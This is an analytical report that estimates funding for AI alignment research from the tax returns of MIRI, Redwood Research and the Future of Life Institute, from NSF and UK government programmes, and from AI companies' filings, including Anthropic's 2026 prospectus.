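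Even without fraud, a pledge backed by shares can lose most of its value. Suppose a donor promises $10 million a year for five years and sets aside shares worth $50 million. The donor sells $10 million of them for the first payment, and the price then falls by 80 percent and stays there. The remaining shares are worth $8 million, so recipients get $18 million, or 36 percent of the amount promised. If the donor had sold all the shares on the first day, recipients would have got the full $50 million.

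For pledges like this, it seems best to record the number of shares or coins as well as their value on the day of the announcement, and to count money only once the recipient has sold the asset or received cash. For his 2020 to 2024 pledge, Tallinn instead set a minimum using the lowest price of ether in each year, which made the pledge less impressive when he announced it but easier to keep.

Selling early would not have fully protected the Future Fund's grantees, because the estate could also pursue cash, but it would have helped with gifts made long before the bankruptcy. In its settlement with Effective Ventures' US charity, the estate recovered all $22.5 million the charity had received in 2022 but gave up its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019.

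## What recipients' own accounts show: MIRI, Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute

Funders' records leave out most gifts from individuals and rarely show when a recipient used the money. Recipients' tax returns help with both problems, because a charity has to report all its income and spending on Form 990. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest alignment organisations, and its returns give usable figures from 2010 onwards. Redwood Research, a laboratory in Berkeley, has filed since 2021.

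Revenue on these returns means contributions, investment income, and gains or losses on assets the charity sold during the year. Expenses are all the charity's costs for the year, including grants to others. Net assets are what it owned at year-end minus what it owed. Wages combine the form's two pay lines, one for officers and key employees and one for everyone else, and exclude payroll taxes and benefits. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

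| Organisation and year | Revenue | Expenses | Wages | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| MIRI, 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| MIRI, 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 29.6 |
| MIRI, 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| MIRI, 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 19.7 |
| MIRI, 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Redwood, 2021 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.6 |
| Redwood, 2022 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
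| Redwood, 2023 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Redwood, 2024 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

### Why spending is the better measure

MIRI's revenue more than tripled in 2021, while its expenses fell by 12 percent. Most of the increase came from two cryptocurrency gifts: $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Without them, contributions to MIRI would have been about $6.2 million, less than in 2020.

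The next year, revenue fell by 93 percent. MIRI kept working by drawing on its savings, and from 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million while taking in $5.3 million. Its expenses, which stayed between $5 million and $8 million in every year in the table, reflect its activity much better than its revenue, which rose sharply and then collapsed.

MIRI had enough net assets to cover about two years and four months of spending at its 2024 rate, with no new income. Net assets can change for reasons that don't appear in revenue or expenses. In 2022, they fell by $2.4 million more than MIRI's deficit, probably because investments it had not yet sold lost value.

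Redwood is a more extreme case, with revenue of $22,060 and expenses of $2.9 million in 2024. The two measures were closer over all four years, when revenue totaled $36.0 million and expenses $30.6 million, but that is little help to someone who wants a figure for one year. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant of more than $70 million could make the next jump in revenue much larger.

Some of these organisations' spending goes to work other than alignment research. MIRI does advocacy as well as research. Redwood used to run Constellation, a shared office for people working on AI safety, which became a separate charity in 2023. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* lists revenue of $6.0 million and expenses of $2.8 million for the new charity that year. Redwood's own expenses fell by 77 percent in 2024, but its research probably shrank by less, because part of the spending had moved to Constellation's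 tax return.

### Total expenses for each dollar of wages

Outsiders often know roughly how many people an organisation employs and what they earn, but not what it spends in total. The ratio of expenses to wages helps them estimate that total. The grant seekers' guide that counted Open Philanthropy's giving put this ratio at 1.6 for MIRI and 3.3 for Redwood, and suggested about 2 as a rule of thumb. Simple averages of each organisation's ratios for 2021 to 2023 also round to 1.6 and 3.3.

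| Expenses divided by wages | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Four years combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Redwood | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The 2024 returns therefore change little for MIRI, whose ratio has stayed between 1.5 and 1.9 since 2017. Redwood's ratio rose slightly, but the increase is misleading. Siviq's copy of Redwood's 2024 return lists expenses by type, so they can be removed one at a time.

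| Redwood's 2024 expenses | Amount | Divided by wages |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $2.92 million | 3.9 |
| Without the transfer to Constellation | $2.24 million | 3.0 |
| Also without payments to three computing suppliers | $1.62 million | 2.2 |
| Also treating a contractor's pay for research management as wages | $1.62 million | 1.9 |

The transfer to Constellation was worth $680,000, mostly in improvements to leased offices. The return describes it as part of Redwood's grant of the whole Constellation programme to the new charity. That wording suggests Redwood had already handed over other parts of the programme, perhaps in 2023, which would help explain the high ratio for that year too.

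Redwood paid its computing suppliers, DigitalOcean, Lambda and OpenAI, a total of $623,000, or 84 percent of what it paid in wages. Redwood runs experiments on language models, while MIRI has mostly done theoretical work that needs little computing power. After these adjustments, Redwood's ratio is at the top of MIRI's range.

An estimate of research costs should exclude the transfer but include computing, which the experiments require. That makes about 3 a fair ratio for Redwood in 2024. This ratio comes from one laboratory with six employees, so one large computing bill or one departure would change it noticeably.

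MIRI's return for 2022 lists 32 employees, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and Redwood's lists 38, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. MIRI spent about $167,000 per employee that year and Redwood about $336,000, but their wages per employee were much closer, at $111,000 and $133,000. These are not costs per full-time researcher, because the form counts everyone who received wages during the year, including part-time staff and people who left.

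The ratio needs to include both wage lines. MIRI's pay for officers and key employees rose from $0.5 million in 2022 to $3.1 million in 2024, but its total wages rose by only 22 percent. MIRI had probably moved many of its researchers from the "other salaries" line to the line for officers and key employees. Dividing by "other salaries" alone would give a ratio of 5.5 for MIRI in 2024 and 21 for Redwood.

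### The Future of Life Institute's $665 million gift

In 2021 Buterin also gave cryptocurrency, usually valued at $665 million, to the Future of Life Institute. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows contributions of $670.5 million for that year, compared with $0.5 million in 2020.

A charity values a donated asset at its price on the day of the gift. If the price falls before the charity sells, it still reports the contribution at the original figure and records the difference as a loss. The institute lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021. If all of that loss came from Buterin's gift, and the institute sold the whole gift that year, the sale raised about $541 million, or 81 percent of the original figure. The institute's total assets at the end of the year were $537 million, which is consistent with that estimate.

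The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which cover 2022 and 2023, show a further net investment loss of $150.8 million for 2022. It is unclear how much of this was on cryptocurrency, because the institute had by then put at least some of the money into publicly traded securities. The losses for the two years total $274 million, or 41 percent of the gift's original value.

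None of these figures is a good estimate of what the gift added to AI safety work in 2021, when the institute's total expenses were $16.1 million. The grant seekers' guide leaves the $665 million out of its yearly chart, which seems right, though the money should then be counted in the years when someone spends it.

### Where the money went next

The Future of Life Institute's spending is hard to count because most of the money left the institute in 2022 and some of it has since come back. The table, in millions of dollars, uses the institute's tax returns, its own statements and, for 2025, its audited *Financial Statements*.

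| Year | Contributions | Total expenses | Grants made | Expenses without grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

The $379 million of expenses in 2022 is almost as misleading as the contributions in 2021. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, both related to the institute. Kindora dates both grants 2025, but the Lightcone Foundation's 2022 return, available on Siviq, shows the same $162,587,667 arriving that year from a related organisation. The Future of Life Foundation was also formed in 2022, according to Cause IQ. The two grants account for about half of the $372.7 million, and Kindora's list doesn't contain enough other large grants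 to explain the rest.

The Lightcone Foundation is a different organisation from Lightcone Infrastructure, which FTX's estate sued. The foundation had no employees in 2022, and all four members of its board also sat on the institute's five-member board, so largely the same people controlled the money after its legal owner changed. The foundation paid out $10 million that year, all to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and kept $147.7 million.

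Some of the money then returned to the institute. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant of $21,050,000 to the institute and dates it 2026. The institute's 2024 return reports contributions just $86,620 above that amount, so the grant was almost certainly paid in 2024. In 2025 the foundation gave the institute another $45.2 million, and all other donors together gave less than $37,000.

Adding up contributions from every return would therefore count much of Buterin's gift more than once. The institute reported $665 million in 2021, the Lightcone Foundation reported $162.6 million in 2022, and the institute reported $66.2 million in 2024 and 2025. These add up to $894 million, although the gift had lost a large part of its value before most of the money moved.

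The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page lists $85,000 of income from individual and new donors in 2024 and says the institute's endowment covered the rest of its costs. Its tax return for that year lists $21.1 million in contributions. Both can be right, because the page counts the Lightcone Foundation's money as the institute's own endowment, while the return counts it as a gift from another organisation.

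These transfers would dominate any total for the three organisations in this section. Their combined revenue was $589 million in 2021 and minus $72 million in 2022, because the institute's losses on sales exceeded everything the three took in. Their combined expenses rose from $25 million to $397 million. Leaving out the institute's grants, they spent about $24 million in 2022. This is the only 2022 total that gives much idea of the organisations' size, although the institute's genuine grants to outside researchers then have to be counted in the recipients' figures.

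Little of the Future of Life Institute's spending goes to alignment research in the strict sense. Siviq's copy of its 2024 return lists grants for research on nuclear war, global governance and biodiversity, and $1.9 million spent on advertising. In 2025 the institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than it spent on payroll.

### How accurate the returns are

The total expenses on the institute's Form 990 closely match those in its accounts. The return's figure was $9,429 higher than the one in the institute's statements for 2022 and $3,156 higher for 2023, differences of 0.02 percent or less. For 2024, the return and the audited accounts report the same expenses, to the dollar.

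Revenue matches much less closely. For 2022 it was minus $85.6 million on the return and plus $4.4 million in the institute's statements. The figures differ because the return subtracts losses on assets sold from revenue, while the statements put all investment gains and losses on a separate line below expenses. Both show the same net assets. This is another reason to prefer expenses when combining figures from different kinds of accounts.

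Three years from one organisation is a very small sample, and agreement between a return and a set of accounts only shows that someone copied the totals correctly. How a charity sorts its expenses into categories is more open to question. Accounting researchers have long been suspicious of charities that raise money but report no fundraising costs. Redwood and the institute both reported zero fundraising expenses for 2024, although the institute mentions "limited fundraising" that year on its website. The cost may have been trivial, or staff may have recorded it under another heading. Either way, total expenses would be the same, so the question matters more for judging a charity's efficiency than for measuring the field.

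The institute's website and its return also differ on grants, which make up 49 percent of 2024 spending on the website but 43 percent on the return. Adding the $990,295 that the return lists as "grant service contracts" brings the share to 49 percent, so the website probably counts those contracts as grants.

Redwood's return deserves more caution because no independent accountant audited or reviewed its accounts for 2024. Redwood's net assets fell by $1.8 million that year, although its deficit was $2.9 million. The return lists the $1.1 million difference, more than a third of the year's expenses, as a "book/tax" adjustment without further explanation. The adjustment may just result from separating Constellation's lease and other property from Redwood's, but an outsider can't confirm this.

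Sites that republish the returns add errors. Kindora misdates grants and describes the institute's return as a Form 990-PF, although the institute is not a private foundation. The site can still help trace payments. It lists a $161,865 grant from the institute to Good Ventures for an AI fellowship programme, which is almost certainly the unexplained payment on Good Ventures' return.

### Recipients with no return of their own

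Adding up the expenses of every alignment charity, after removing grants between them, would miss a lot of research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, so it files no Form 990, and its spending can't be distinguished in the university's accounts. Some of its support passes through a charity that does file, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received $365,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2024 for collaboration with the centre. A tally of charities' expenses would probably include that money, but not the $2.1 million for the centre listed in Good Ventures' return.

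Funding for projects with fiscal sponsors is just as hard to trace. In 2024 the institute paid $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for four named organisations and some university research on nuclear war. The institute's return doesn't divide that sum among the five, and the community foundation's own return combines its spending on them with all its other spending.

Companies that do research under contract appear only in the payer's records, if at all. The institute paid Mithril Security, a French company, $1.45 million in 2024 for research on the security of computing hardware and systems. This payment appears in the institute's Form 990 because charities must list their five highest-paid contractors there. The institute paid 14 contractors more than $100,000 each, so the other nine are not named.

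For-profit laboratories often get their money from investors instead of donors. Conjecture, a London company that has worked on alignment, had raised $25 million in venture capital by early 2025. None of that would appear in a grants database or a US charity's tax return.

A small British company's public accounts are little help in working out its income or spending if they omit the profit and loss account. If the company's net assets fall from £2 million to £1.5 million in a year, it could have spent £500,000 and earned nothing, or spent £10.5 million and earned £10 million.

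Such a company still has to publish its average number of employees, which allows a rough estimate of its total spending. If it has 20 people earning an average of £80,000, its wages are £1.6 million. Its total spending would be about £2.6 million if its ratio of spending to wages matched MIRI's for 2021 to 2024, and £5 million if it matched Redwood's. Knowing whether the company runs large experiments would narrow that range more than knowing its exact salaries would.

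## Government money: the US National Science Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute

Public agencies also pay for alignment research, and their award databases list university projects that don't appear in the universities' own accounts. But some public programmes include private money, and it is often unclear from the award summaries whether a project is about alignment.

Both problems affect a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for about a quarter of federally funded basic research. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on AI systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. It offered $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The call came "after a year of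 negotiation," according to the forum notice *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the $20 million

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and wrote in its database that NSF "will regrant the funds." The two $2.5 million entries for NSF in the Good Ventures Foundation return add up to the same amount, and NSF opened the programme during the accounting year the return covers. The "general support" payment is therefore almost certainly the first half of Open Philanthropy's share.

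The same $5 million appears in three sets of records, which makes it easy to count more than once.

| What someone adds up | Total |
|---|---|
| NSF's programme, as announced | $20 million |
| The same, plus Open Philanthropy's grant to NSF | $25 million |
| The same, plus Good Ventures' two payments to NSF | $30 million |

The correct total is $20 million, of which the US government supplied $15 million. The grant seekers' guide mentions Open Philanthropy's $5 million but still counts the full $10 million for 2023 as academic funding. If half of the $5 million went to each round, adding the guide's $10 million to Open Philanthropy's own total would count $2.5 million twice.

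Award records don't help separate government money from private money. The abstract of one NSF award, for assessing the safety of autonomous systems, credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy but doesn't give each funder's share. NSF decided who received the money. The private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could only observe the review process and read the proposals and anonymous reviews.

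### How much of the first round was for alignment

The first round was slightly larger than planned. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects and published a short summary of each. The table sorts the projects by main subject.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities leading them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping generative AI within intended limits | 2 | Harvard; University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
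| Safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2 | Michigan; Pennsylvania |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin–Madison |
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 6 | Princeton; Virginia Tech; Illinois; Pennsylvania; Virginia; Nebraska–Lincoln |

Only the first two projects clearly concern alignment. The Harvard project looks for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The UCLA project, shared with the University of Illinois, develops ways to check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences.

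NSF's announcement doesn't list an amount for each project. If each received the average of $991,000, the two projects would have received about $2 million together, or 18 percent of the round. Under the programme's limits, they could have received at most $3 million combined. Counting the two reinforcement learning projects as well seems defensible, because AI companies use the same technique to train language models. That would bring the estimate to about $4 million.

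The average could be far from any one project's funding. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that one of the University of Pennsylvania's two projects was in the smaller funding category and the other in the larger.

The terms of the call probably help explain why so few projects were about alignment. Every proposal had to define a safety property for a whole system and explain how to test it rigorously, which is easier for a car that must not hit anything than for a chatbot that should be honest. The call did mention a central alignment problem (systems that competently pursue unintended objectives) and methods for interpreting a model's internal logic, but none of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability.

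The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although the grant seekers' guide had listed adversarial robustness as an expected topic. Classifying the awards from early descriptions of the programme could therefore produce errors in both directions.

The second round included more work on autonomous systems. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two of the round's awards, both starting in October 2024. Neither is clearly about alignment. One is for testing and repairing self-driving car software, and the other is for combining two approaches to machine learning.

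### The UK institute's budget

The British government has spent far more on its AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In April 2023 the government announced £100 million of initial funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025.

DSIT allocated £66 million to the institute for the 2025/26 financial year. The government's 2025 spending review then gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's spending plans spread this over four years, at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Although the total is much larger than the original £100 million, the annual amount is 9 percent lower than in 2025/26. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices,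 a real cut of 16 percent.

These are planned budgets, and actual spending may differ. The institute is a directorate of DSIT, so its spending is included in the department's accounts. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models. That number gives some idea of the institute's activity but not of what the tests cost.

The budget is a single line, so it doesn't separate running costs, evaluations and grants. The institute's grant programmes are easier to identify.

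| Grant programme | Announced size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI safety grants | £8.5 million | Risks from AI's effects on society and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Security, misuse and protecting critical systems |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Alignment research |

The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its money counts as AI safety or security funding, but most of it probably doesn't count as alignment funding in the strict sense. The Alignment Project fits the strict definition best. Its £27 million is worth about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound, many times the roughly $2 million that went to alignment in NSF's first round.

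### Company money inside the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project combines government and private money. The UK government announced in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that £5.6 million of the £27 million would come from OpenAI, with more from Microsoft and others. OpenAI's share is 21 percent, which leaves at most £21.4 million from the British government. The government's actual contribution must be lower, because the UK AI Security Institute also lists Amazon Web Services, philanthropic funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia among the project's supporters. Amazon Web Services sells computing power, so its contribution could be partly credits instead of cash.

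Some of the project's £27 million in grants presumably comes from the institute's £66 million budget, so adding the two figures would count that money twice, while leaving the project out would miss the outside money. The combined total must be more than £71.6 million, which is the institute's budget plus OpenAI's contribution, and less than £93 million. AI companies' own safety spending may already include their gifts to the project, so adding that spending to the total could count those gifts twice.

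The two official descriptions of the £27 million differ slightly. The government's announcement describes it as money to be "made available through the fund," lists first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, and mentions a second round. The project's own website says the first round alone awarded more than £27 million. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the second round needs new money. If £27 million is the whole fund, some of it may still be waiting for the second round. The website's version seems better to use because it is more specific, but it doesn't establish that the second round will have another £27 million.

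Even if the institute supplied the full £21.4 million for these grants and the projects spent it evenly over two years, that would be only £10.7 million a year, or 18 percent of the institute's £60 million budget. The rest would have to cover staff, testing and other research, including any alignment work by the institute's own researchers.

### Other public programmes

In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. This covers the institute's other work as well as any alignment grants. The £27 million already includes Canada's and Australia's contributions to the Alignment Project.

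Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which looks for mathematical safety guarantees, had a budget of £59 million when it began in 2024. ARIA as a whole received £184 million for 2025/26, according to DSIT, and its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* mentions an increased government commitment from the 2025 spending review. ARIA works on many other subjects, so neither its total funding nor the growth in that funding is a useful guide to spending on AI safety.

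Spending by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, is even harder to include in a total for alignment research. In 2022 it announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of the priorities, along with health, agriculture and defence. In 2023 it awarded £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium based at the University of Southampton. Counting all this money as alignment funding would more than triple a British total based on the institute's £66 million budget, but most of the added money would be for other research.

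NSF also funds relevant work outside its dedicated safety programme. A record of its award for *Controlling Generative Models* shows $594,753 for Cornell University over three years, from the agency's general programme for research on robust AI. The University of Arizona reports a five-year, $500,000 NSF award to Xiaolong Ma for safety protocols that stop generative models from producing harmful material. Together, the two awards are worth slightly more than an average project in the first round of the safety programme.

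### Searching award databases

A keyword search can find awards like these, but, as with the Good Ventures return, it also catches irrelevant awards and misses relevant ones. The example below uses the titles and summaries of 21 records: the 11 first-round projects described by NSF and ten award records on one page of CPS-VO. For this test, only the Harvard and UCLA projects count as alignment projects.

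| Search term | Records returned | About alignment | Alignment projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "align" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "safety" | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| "align" or "generative" | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The search for "align" finds the UCLA project but misses Harvard's. It also returns two records for a project on charging electric vehicles, because they describe individual drivers' interests as not "fully aligned" with the network's. A search for "truthfulness," a common topic in alignment research, would return the same two records because the word is in the project's title.

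The word "align" appears only in the last sentence of the UCLA summary, in a list of the project's possible benefits. If the researchers had described those benefits without that word, the search would have found no alignment projects, even though the research would have been the same.

Searching for "safety" returns both alignment projects and 11 other records, including one about robots that map construction sites to protect workers. The search works much better for the wider category of technical AI safety. If that category includes all 11 first-round projects and the two second-round awards, the search finds 12 of the 13 and returns only one irrelevant record. The one it misses has "safe" in its title but not "safety."

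The third search looks best, but only because it was designed after reading the records. It would return many more false matches in the full database, which contains far more awards on other subjects. A fairer test would choose the search terms using one set of awards and try them on another.

Searching by programme can be more reliable. NSF told applicants to begin their proposal titles with "SLES," and a search for that term finds both of the programme's awards among the ten CPS-VO records and nothing else. But the same search would miss the Cornell and Arizona awards. A practical approach would be to start with the dedicated programmes, add several keyword searches, and read every summary before counting the money.

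A single project can also have several records, because NSF often makes separate awards to the universities working on a joint project. The two electric vehicle records, for example, have the same title and abstract but different lead researchers and award numbers. It would be correct to add their amounts but count them as one project.

### The academic contribution

The grant seekers' guide estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year through ordinary academic funding, rather than grants from the specialist funders covered earlier. Its best guess was about $1 million a year before adding the NSF programme.

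The range is wide mainly because it depends on which research counts. The lower figure includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the upper one also includes related work by others. Different judgments about how much credit related work deserves can easily produce a range this wide. For example, NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. If 2 percent of that is related to AI safety and each related dollar counts as 1 cent, the contribution is $0.2 million. If 15 percent is related and each dollar counts as 40 cents, it is $60 million.

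The lower bound now looks too low. The Cornell and Arizona awards alone provide about $298,000 a year when spread over their terms, and a search of the whole database would probably find others. The upper bound is harder to test because it depends on how much of the money for thousands of projects with other main purposes should count as alignment funding.

One reason to count related work is that universities do a great deal of research on robustness, interpretability and safe reinforcement learning, and alignment researchers use some of the results. The researcher Gavin Leech has argued that the academic contribution is large even after a heavy discount. Counting only specialist funders would mean treating all of this research as worthless for alignment, which is surely wrong.

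But much of this research would happen without any concern about alignment, and a method that helps a drone cope with bad weather may be little help in detecting whether a language model is deceiving its users. Many of the academic groups best known for AI safety also get much of their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, so including their full budgets would count those grants twice.

The case for counting interpretability as alignment research is stronger than the case for counting robustness, because understanding a model's internal workings could help researchers check what it is aiming at. NSF's call provides a useful test for robustness projects, since it excluded work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. Applying that test would remove a lot of general machine learning research from the total, but the range would still be wide.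 Even in NSF's first round, the total is $10.9 million if every project counts and about $2 million if only the two alignment projects do.

Award searches also miss some students because NSF's graduate fellowships fund the student instead of a particular project. The fellowships support about 2,000 students a year at a total cost of roughly $98 million. If 1 percent of the fellows worked on alignment, they would receive nearly $1 million a year, about as much as the guide's best guess for all ordinary academic funding.

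## Spending inside AI companies

AI companies employ many alignment researchers and pay for their work out of sales revenue and investors' money. That spending is missing from grant databases and charities' tax returns.

Company accounts rarely show how much is spent on alignment, because US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending but not what it was for. If a company expanded its alignment team and made equal cuts to the team working on faster models, the total would stay the same. Alphabet's total also combines Google DeepMind's work with research on search, phones and self-driving cars.

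For accounting years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new US rule will require public companies to split their main expense lines by type of cost, such as employees' pay and depreciation. This should help outsiders estimate the average cost of an employee, but it will not show spending on alignment researchers separately.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty does not require the company to spend a minimum amount on safety.

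The table shows the company's costs in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from a leaked draft described in Nolan's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026). The first-half 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which uses the amended filing of 2 November. Total costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

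| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Total costs | Computing and infrastructure | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 58% |
| January to June 2026 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 17.0 | 8.9 | 53% |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 56% |

Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra lists an expense line for safety, though the prospectus could mention safety staff or budgets in its text. Any such passage would need careful reading, because a company selling shares has an obvious reason to play down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic does this, but that is one commentator's judgement.

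The computing line includes the cost of answering customers' requests as well as research. The research organisation Epoch AI used press reports to roughly divide 2025 spending into $4.1 billion for training models, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The total is $9.7 billion, about $3 billion less than the total costs in the leaked draft. Most of the gap is in costs other than computing. Pay in shares could explain much of it, since the press figures came from a measure of profit that companies often adjust to exclude such pay.

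OpenAI had also filed a draft prospectus by mid-2026, according to PitchBook (2026), but the filing was confidential, so outsiders could not check it for safety spending. Writing in the newsletter *AI* in late October, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI's share sale in 2027.

### The $32 million estimate for 2023

Without a figure from the companies, an outsider has to build one from the number of people. The grant seekers' guide did this for four companies in 2023. It asked what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits like MIRI or Redwood Research, and used a simple formula:

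team size × gross salary × 2 = yearly cost

The factor of two covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing, and is based on the two nonprofits' ratios of expenses to wages.

| Company | Employees | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
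| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The guide estimated combined spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the midpoint of each team-size range by the cost per person gives $30.5 million. The guide doubles salary to get the cost per person, but it lists $600,000 for Anthropic, where doubling the $360,000 salary gives $720,000. Correcting this would raise the $30.5 million total to $33.5 million.

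The combined range looks more precise than the inputs justify. The four low figures add up to $12 million and the four high ones to $73 million. The guide's range is narrower because it comes from a simulation that draws a value for each company at random, and four low draws rarely happen together. This is reasonable if the errors are independent. But if the author defined safety staff too narrowly, the estimates for all four companies would be too low.

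The $32 million figure still shows how small these teams seemed in 2023, but it is a poor guide to 2026, when one of the four companies has more than 30 times as many employees.

### Updating the model

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35.3 billion for the year to September 2026. Dividing this by revenue per employee gives roughly 5,300 employees.

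The number working on safety is much less certain. A cautious minimum is 40, the top of the 2023 range. If the team had grown in proportion to the company, it would have about 800 people. The actual number is probably in between, because a company growing this fast has to hire many people for sales, products and infrastructure. The baseline below uses 180, roughly the geometric mean of 40 and 800. It keeps the old salary of $360,000 and the factor of two, for a total of $130 million.

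Pay has almost certainly risen, mostly through shares. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was minus 3 percent before adjustments and 15 percent after them, a difference of about $3.1 billion. Around $2 billion of that was for matching donations. If the remaining $1.1 billion was all pay in shares, it averages about $840,000 a year per employee, including executives. A typical researcher's figure could be higher or lower, partly because accounting rules can delay the cost of some share awards until a company goes public.

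Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the rest at the baseline. The computing rows use Anthropic's average rate for the first nine months of 2026, about $25 billion a year.

| Assumption changed | Anthropic's yearly safety spending |
|---|---|
| None (180 people, $360,000 salary, factor of 2) | $130 million |
| Team of 40 | $29 million |
| Team of 800 | $576 million |
| Factor of 1.6, as at MIRI | $104 million |
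| Factor of 3.3, as at Redwood | $214 million |
| Add $840,000 a person in shares | $281 million |
| Add 1% of the company's computing | $380 million |
| Add 5% of the company's computing | $1.4 billion |

Among the staff assumptions, team size matters most. But if the safety team used only about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's computing, that computing would cost as much as the middle estimate of all the team's other costs. The team's computing use mattered less in 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on computing, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The team would then have needed about 3.5 percent of the computing to match the same estimate.

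There is no good public figure for the share of computing that safety teams use. A rough estimate assumes that research still takes 60 percent of Anthropic's computing, as in Epoch AI's split for 2025, and that safety staff use 3.4 percent of that, matching their share of the workforce. Their computing would then cost about $510 million a year, four times the baseline. The true cost could be far lower, because much alignment research uses small models or studies ones already trained. It could also be higher, because salespeople and lawyers don't need research computing, so their share would go to researchers.

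The factor of two is supposed to include computing, but it looks too low for an AI company. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures from those accounts, research computing alone cost about three times as much as staff at Minimax and 2.5 times as much at Z.ai. If Anthropic's safety researchers used as much computing relative to their salaries, the right factor would be closer to five than to two.

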